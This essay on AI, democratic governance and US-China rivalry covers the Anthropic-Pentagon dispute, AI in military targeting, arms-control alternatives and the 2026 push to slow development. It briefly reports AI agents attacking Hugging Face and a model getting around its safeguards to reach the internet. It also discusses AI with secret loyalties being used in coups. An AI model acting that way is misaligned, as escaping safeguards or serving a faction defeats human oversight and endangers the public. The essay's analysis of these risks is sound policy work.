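The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Their contracts allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks people without human approval. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

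Anthropic objected to autonomous killing because it did not think Claude was reliable enough, and to surveillance because the law had not kept up with what AI can do. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Officials could never have read through the movements, purchases and online posts of millions of people, but an AI system could combine them into a profile of each person. A promise to obey the law therefore does not rule out mass surveillance.

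The Pentagon answered that the elected government, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call them for an exception when they needed one. A commander under attack could hardly wait for a company to answer. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore mostly about who would have the power to prevent such uses.

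On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either exclude it as a danger to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions because the country needed it. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing that "we are very close here".

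Two courts reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The designation in her case was based on a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter the model or shut it down after delivery. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

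The second designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend it because they did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military needed. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not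 think openly enforcing a restriction was the kind of risk the law meant.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials supported the request, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. By 20 November the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the rehearing. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

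The dispute shows that a company's refusal is a weak safeguard, though it does not show that the government has used Claude against Americans. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and other companies have now seen that refusing can hurt a company. Judge Lin's ruling is evidence on the other side, since courts in an authoritarian state would be unlikely to find that the president had unlawfully punished a critic.

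In a clearer case, AI helped a democratic government act against its own principles. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That September a federal judge ruled that the administration's wider policy of deporting foreigners for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. The ruling did not depend on the use of AI. Officials could have searched some accounts by hand, and AI mainly made it practical to search so many.

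### AI in the war with Iran

Trump's order against Anthropic on 27 February 2026 gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. CNBC reported that the US military used Anthropic's models to support its operations in Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

That March, The Washington Post reported that Palantir's Maven system, which was using Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that they were using AI to sort through large amounts of data. He said people would always make the final decision about what to strike.

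On the first day of the war, a missile destroyed a girls' primary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, most of them children. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had relied on intelligence from when the building was still part of the base.

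These reports do not show that AI selected the school, or that anyone relied on AI to check the target. Old data can mislead a human planner just as easily. An AI system could make such a mistake more likely by passing along old records faster than people can check them, or less likely by comparing each record with recent satellite images. To find out which happened at Minab, investigators would need to know what data went into the system, what it recommended and who reviewed the result.

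Cooper's assurance that people decide is important, but it reveals little about how carefully they do so. American commanders said they had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers checking them all that day without a break would each have had less than half an hour per target. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before, so the pace does not prove carelessness. But without records of how long the checks took and how often officers rejected a recommendation, the public cannot tell whether human approval was a real safeguard.

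### Governing without soldiers and officials

Gene Sharp's theory of nonviolent resistance starts from the fact that a ruler needs many people to obey. This dependence also protects democracies. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough legislators got into the building to vote the decree down within hours. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so.

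Advanced AI could weaken this protection by doing the work of people who might refuse orders. Autonomous drones could replace some soldiers and riot police. Software could watch the population, choose whom to arrest and do the jobs of officials who resign. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use such systems to seize power even in an established democracy. They worry especially about AI that is loyal to one leader instead of the law, AI with secret loyalties that its developers have built in, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

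Smaller numbers also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose an illegal plan needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. If AI cuts the number to ten, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. In practice people influence one another, so either most obey or most refuse. But with only ten people, a leader can choose those least likely to object.

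Elections do not remove this danger, because a constitution cannot enforce itself. If a president ignores a court's ruling, the judges depend on officials to follow the law rather than the president. Replacing those officials with obedient machines could change more in a democracy than in a dictatorship, which has fewer limits on power to lose.

The fear of secret loyalties also bears on the Anthropic case. A government has good reason to ask whether a company could influence the AI in its weapons, even if there is no evidence that Anthropic tried. But if the military removes every limit a company has set, its systems may obey whoever commands them, whether or not the orders are lawful. AI that refused clearly illegal orders could preserve some of the protection soldiers now provide. Somebody would still have to decide which orders it refuses, and if that were a single company or president,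 very few people would still hold the power.

Today's AI systems are far from able to replace an army or a civil service. They also depend on people who run data centres and power stations and make repairs, and those people could go on strike. The same technology could help journalists and legislators uncover a plot. How concentrated power becomes will depend partly on how a country pursues its lead. Several competing laboratories would spread control more widely than the single "Manhattan Project-like" programme that the congressional commission wanted. Such a programme would also be secret, so fewer people would be able to notice if someone misused it.

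### The garrison state

Americans have worried before that military competition would destroy their democracy. In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell argued that constant danger, made worse by modern air power, might bring "specialists on violence" to power in many countries, including democracies. These specialists would need to be skilled managers and propagandists as well as soldiers. Elections and legislatures might survive in name, but the rulers would direct the economy towards war and make everyone work for it.

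The Cold War then brought more than 40 years of the danger Lasswell had in mind, but the United States did not become a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) attributes this to Americans' distrust of central power and to the separation of powers, which gave opponents of a stronger state many chances to block it. Congress never put President Truman's plan for universal military training into effect, opposition to taxes limited military budgets, and the government bought most of its weapons from private companies instead of making them itself. Friedberg argues that these limits also helped the United States win, because they left it with a stronger economy than the heavily militarised Soviet Union.

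This is good evidence that a democracy can compete for decades and remain a democracy. But Friedberg writes mainly about taxes, conscription and industry, and the record on civil liberties is worse. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups it considered subversive. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. American institutions did correct these abuses, but only after many years. Congress investigated them in 1975 and later passed a law to control surveillance for intelligence purposes.

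Cold War competition also helped extend democratic rights. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the legal historian Mary Dudziak shows that American leaders thought racial segregation helped Soviet propaganda, especially in the newly independent countries of Asia and Africa. The Justice Department made this point to the Supreme Court in 1952 in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Two years later the court declared segregated state schools unconstitutional, and Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, announced the ruling abroad within an hour. Dudziak does not say that the Cold War was the only cause of reform, and she shows that it also gave the government a reason to silence some critics, such as the singer Paul Robeson, who lost his passport after criticizing American racism overseas.

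In Dudziak's account, the rivalry helped because both sides wanted to win over people in other countries, who could see how the United States treated its own citizens. A contest over chips or weapons does not create the same pressure. Competition with China might create it if foreign governments choosing between American and Chinese AI cared how each country used AI at home. American leaders would then have a practical reason to limit surveillance.

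Friedberg's explanation may also apply less well to AI. Congress could limit the Cold War state because the state needed the public's taxes and, until 1973, its conscripts. A government that replaced many of its soldiers and officials with software would need less cooperation from the public, so the public would have less power to limit it by refusing to cooperate. Limits on the government would then depend largely on whether Congress and the courts could restrain the president by law alone.

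Two widely used indices suggest that these restraints have weakened. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate each country's elections, its freedom of expression and association, and how well its courts and legislature check the government, then combines their answers into a liberal democracy score. In its March 2026 report, the American score for 2025 was 24 per cent lower than the year before, and V-Dem stopped classing the United States as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. It now classes the country as an electoral democracy, which has free and competitive elections but weaker limits on those who win them. Freedom House, an American research group, scores countries out of 100 on political rights and civil liberties. It still rates the United States as free, but gave it 81 for 2025, down from 94 in 2010.

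Both indices depend on their raters' judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng found that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Their data end before the recent fall in the American score, so they cannot show whether that fall is exaggerated. Neither index measures the use of AI or shows that rivalry with China caused the decline. But V-Dem attributes much of the fall to weaker checks on the president, and Friedberg argues that such checks helped keep the United States from becoming a garrison state.

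## Ways to defend values without superiority

Courts and legislatures may restrain a democracy's own leaders, but they cannot restrain its rivals. Step 5 of the argument holds that only superiority can do this, which is true only if everything else a democracy could try would fail. It has at least five other policies to choose from, and it can combine them. (Bargaining from a lead begins with superiority, but only in order to trade it away.)

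| Policy | What the rival has to do | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency and resilience | Nothing | The attacker finds a weakness that the defender missed |
| Reciprocated steps | Answer concessions with its own | The rival takes the benefit and gives nothing back |
| Verified agreements | Accept monitoring | The rival cheats where nobody can look |
| Bargaining from a lead | Trust the leader's promise | The rival expects the leader to break it |
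| Slowing down together | Slow down as well | Somebody keeps going |

### Making it survivable to be behind

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) wants democracies to keep enough technological, economic and military capability to deter aggression, a standard of sufficiency that does not depend on guessing what a rival wants. He agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has not shown how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination.

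For nuclear forces, sufficiency means having weapons that would survive a first strike. Katzke and Futerman recall that in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the temptation to strike first by giving priority to "highly survivable systems". A country behind in AI can likewise keep its weapons survivable with the countermeasures Fearon describes, such as decoys.

Resilience is the ability to keep working during an attack and recover quickly afterwards. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. In February 2022, a week before the Russian invasion, Ukraine's parliament allowed ministries to store their data abroad. Russian missiles hit a government data centre early in the war, but the foreign copies were out of reach.

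Paper ballots can protect a vote count even from a rival with superior AI, which cannot remotely alter paper in a locked room. In November 2020, officials in the US state of Georgia counted about five million paper ballots by hand to check the machine count, and Joe Biden won both counts. Paper ballots do not protect against propaganda before the vote, though.

AI can also strengthen defences by finding and repairing flaws in software before an attacker uses them. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a competition between automated systems that do this. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. A government could pay for such tools in hospitals and water companies, which rarely have many security engineers. AI laboratories could give the maintainers of important software access to a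 new model some weeks before selling it to everyone else.

A security fix helps only if people install it. In March 2017 the developers of Struts, a widely used program for building websites, released a fix for a serious flaw. The American credit agency Equifax failed to install it everywhere, and starting in May, hackers used the flaw to copy the records of about 147 million people. American prosecutors later charged four Chinese army officers with the theft.

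An advocate of superiority can reply that the side with the better model will find flaws that the defender's model misses. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the attacker's model can find 90, and the defender's weaker model finds and repairs the easiest 60. The attacker still has 30 left and may need only one. This is a good argument for staying close to the frontier in cyber security. But if the defender could find and repair the same 90, the attacker would have none left, so the argument supports parity rather than superiority.

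A defender can also arrange its systems so that no single flaw lets an attacker through. If an attacker has to get through four independent barriers and has a 30 per cent chance at each, it will succeed less than 1 per cent of the time (0.3⁴). This figure does not hold if the barriers all run the same software, because they are then not independent.

Resilience would be a poor defense against a superintelligence that could invent weapons faster than anyone could prepare for them. It also does little for allies unless they become resilient too. Taiwan would need its own mines, mobile missiles and fuel stocks no matter how well the United States protected the American power grid.

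### Small steps that invite an answer

Reciprocated steps require more from the rival. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood explained how two hostile countries could begin to reduce tension when neither trusted the other enough to sign an agreement. He called his method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction.

One country announces a small concession, explains its purpose, and carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return. It invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. It keeps making concessions for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, because a suspicious rival will probably take the first one for a trick. If the rival reciprocates, the steps get larger. If the rival exploits a concession, the country resists firmly but no more than it has to, and leaves the offer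 open. No step may weaken the country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press printed his speech, and the two countries signed a test ban within two months. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after 18 months.

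The largest exchange of this kind began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons. He would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, from surface ships and attack submarines. American bombers would come off alert, as would 450 long-range missiles already due for retirement. Gorbachev replied eight days later by promising to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles, to take tactical weapons off ships and submarines, and to remove bombers and 503 long-range missiles from alert. He also stopped nuclear tests for a year. By one common estimate, the two sides together took some 17,000 tactical weapons out of service.

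No inspector checked any of this. Moscow never published a full account of which warheads it had destroyed, and American officials later said that Russia had not kept all its promises. Russia still has perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads.

Advocates of superiority can say that these initiatives succeeded only because the Soviet Union was falling apart, and they are partly right. After the failed coup of August 1991, both governments worried about who would end up with the weapons scattered across the Soviet republics. The concessions also carried little risk, since each country still had thousands of long-range warheads and would have been safe even if the other had cheated. But this supports Osgood's rule that a country should protect its ability to retaliate and take risks with the rest, because Bush could act without first being sure of Gorbachev.

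In AI, it is hard to find a step that the rival can see. Satellites can show tanks leaving a border, but not a company postponing a training run. Some steps are easier to observe. For example, Washington could allow the sale of a fixed number of older chips, and Beijing could let foreign experts test a Chinese model before its release. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety on its own as well as with other countries. Sharing ways to keep AI under control would be a good first step, because Americans would benefit from safer Chinese models even if Beijing offered nothing in return.

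### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, another agreement without inspections, turned out much worse. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were among the first to sign the convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

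The convention came into force in March 1975. By then, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and drug factories that worked secretly on biological weapons. The programme, which also included military institutes, eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons, and tried to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order to start.

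In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but some Western scientists found the Soviet story plausible. After the Soviet collapse, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

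The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military sites.

Biological weapons are a difficult case for advocates of restraint. The United States gave up its weapons, and the Soviet Union responded by expanding its programme and hiding it for more than 15 years. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. Inspections might have corrected this belief earlier, although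 a government that wanted the weapons might have continued anyway.

The United States survived the deception because it did not depend on the treaty for its safety. Its nuclear forces gave Moscow strong reasons not to use biological weapons, and the programme brought the Soviet Union little visible political advantage. American biological weapons would have added little to that deterrent, so the case does not show that the United States should have kept them. The case would be a much stronger argument against an AI agreement if a few months of secret work could give the cheater a decisive strategic advantage. AI work could also be easy to hide, as Biopreparat was, among civilian facilities doing similar work.

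### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would probably start with chips, because AI developers need many of them and only a few companies can make the best ones. They could count new chips as they left the factory and later confirm that each was in a registered data centre. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

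Inspectors would have to look inside the chips to find out what they are being used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the saved copies came from a permitted training run. If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips had taken part in a forbidden run, checking 300 registered chips at random would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those involved (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the sample would not include chips that inspectors didn't know about, such as smuggled ones.

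Other activities would be harder still to check. A company can copy a finished model onto a few disks, and an army can adapt it with far fewer chips than its developer needed. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for training. If that number halves every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need 12,500 in three years, so a limit that covers every dangerous project now will soon miss some. Counting chips also doesn't measure how capable a model is.

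Inspections have to be more reliable when a cheater could gain more. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 4 to a country, successful cheating is worth 5, and getting caught, which restarts the race, is worth 2. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one-third. If successful cheating were worth 20 because it brought a decisive advantage, deterring it would require at least an 89 per cent chance of catching it in time.

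Inspections can also make the inspected country less safe. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein's government complained that UN weapons inspectors in Iraq were spying for the United States. In 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the forces guarding him. An inspector at an AI laboratory could learn its best training methods, how to steal its models, or which cooling system to sabotage.

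Engineers might design a device that reports only whether a chip has broken the rules. Both governments would have to trust the device, and Beijing has already accused Nvidia of building backdoors into its chips. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, though each side would also need to trust the AI.

Aschenbrenner objected that one side could break a treaty in secret and pull ahead. His objection could hold for a treaty against superintelligence but not for more modest ones. If inspectors would notice a violation within a month and the violator needed a year to gain a decisive lead, the other side would have at least 11 months to catch up. If the violator needed only six weeks, the other side could have as little as two weeks.

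### Spending a lead on a deal

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get ahead first and then offer its rival a deal. The rival would have to believe that the United States would share the benefits and would not use its power to overthrow the rival's government. The stronger the United States becomes, the less it would suffer for breaking those promises.

The United States tried something similar when it had a nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and inspect for violations. No country could veto punishment for violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy the weapons before controls were set up. Under either plan, one side had to trust the other in the meantime.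 The UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Stalin wanted his own bomb and might have refused any offer, and the nuclear monopoly did not give the United States a way to make him accept.

Recent history gives Beijing more reasons for doubt. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 the United States left a nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

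Suppose a deal is worth 70 to China if the United States keeps it and 0 if the United States breaks it, while continued competition is worth 40. China should accept only if it thinks the United States is at least 57 per cent likely to keep its word (40/70). If Chinese nuclear forces guaranteed China 30 even after a betrayal, a 25 per cent chance would be enough. A leading country that wants a deal therefore has good reason not to undermine its rival's deterrent. It could also make the offer before its lead is decisive, while the rival can still retaliate, and give up things that are hard to take back. For example, the two countries could share control of some large data centres in a third country.

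Advocates can reply that a rival facing certain defeat will accept even a doubtful promise, but it might instead attack while it still can. A lead small enough to avoid provoking that attack may be too small to force the rival to accept.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

A leader could also use its lead to proceed more cautiously, without any deal. Calls for this became much more prominent in 2026. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and the head of a leading laboratory took up the idea in September.

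In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

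He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

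Amodei insisted that slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore backed much the same limits on chips and distillation as Anthropic had in *2028*, along with stronger protection against model theft. These measures would protect the American lead, but they give Beijing little reason to help. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

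Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his later estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, a shorter period than the delay he hoped for. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese progress would also slow somewhat, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models, but a two-year delay would probably need Beijing's cooperation or much stricter controls.

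President Trump rejected the idea. Rendall and colleagues quote his remark from September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, although he also said that "we have to be careful".

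Some companies slowed down a little anyway. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI should exceed human intelligence and raising the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, observes that OpenAI's leaders are more concerned with how intelligent AI becomes, while Amodei is more concerned with how fast its intelligence increases.

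*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has already taken. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei said this waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

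These measures would slow AI development only slightly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei has offered to slow down to 85. He assumes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach dangerous capabilities, so a 14-day waiting period for each would add at most 84 days.

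Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, Freedom Bunker reports. Over six generations of models, this could add 360 to 540 days, which could use up the whole American lead of six to 12 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could continue with older models while they waited. Even so, a country that keeps waiting will eventually lose a lead of that size unless its rival slows down or it keeps rebuilding the lead.

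Competitors at home are another obstacle. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four of its new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A law would bind all American companies, but it would also give more power to whoever enforced it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI company Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

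### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The Chinese and American governments have been talking about AI, though not about slowing its development. Their teams discussed it in September during trade consultations led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that week, the two countries agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

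ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements about their dialogue on AI. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and that the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

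On 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. Six days later the United States restricted the kind of remote access to certain advanced chips that Chinese companies had been using to train models abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

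Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

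The two governments set the next exchange for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear from public reporting whether it took place that day or produced any agreement. Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), had suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Chinese experts discussing the American proposals at a Hong Kong forum in December opposed a general slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development matters most and wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University accepted that AI had begun to improve itself, but preferred continuous monitoring to a slowdown. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese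 institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. The United States and China could do much of this without either having to fall behind.
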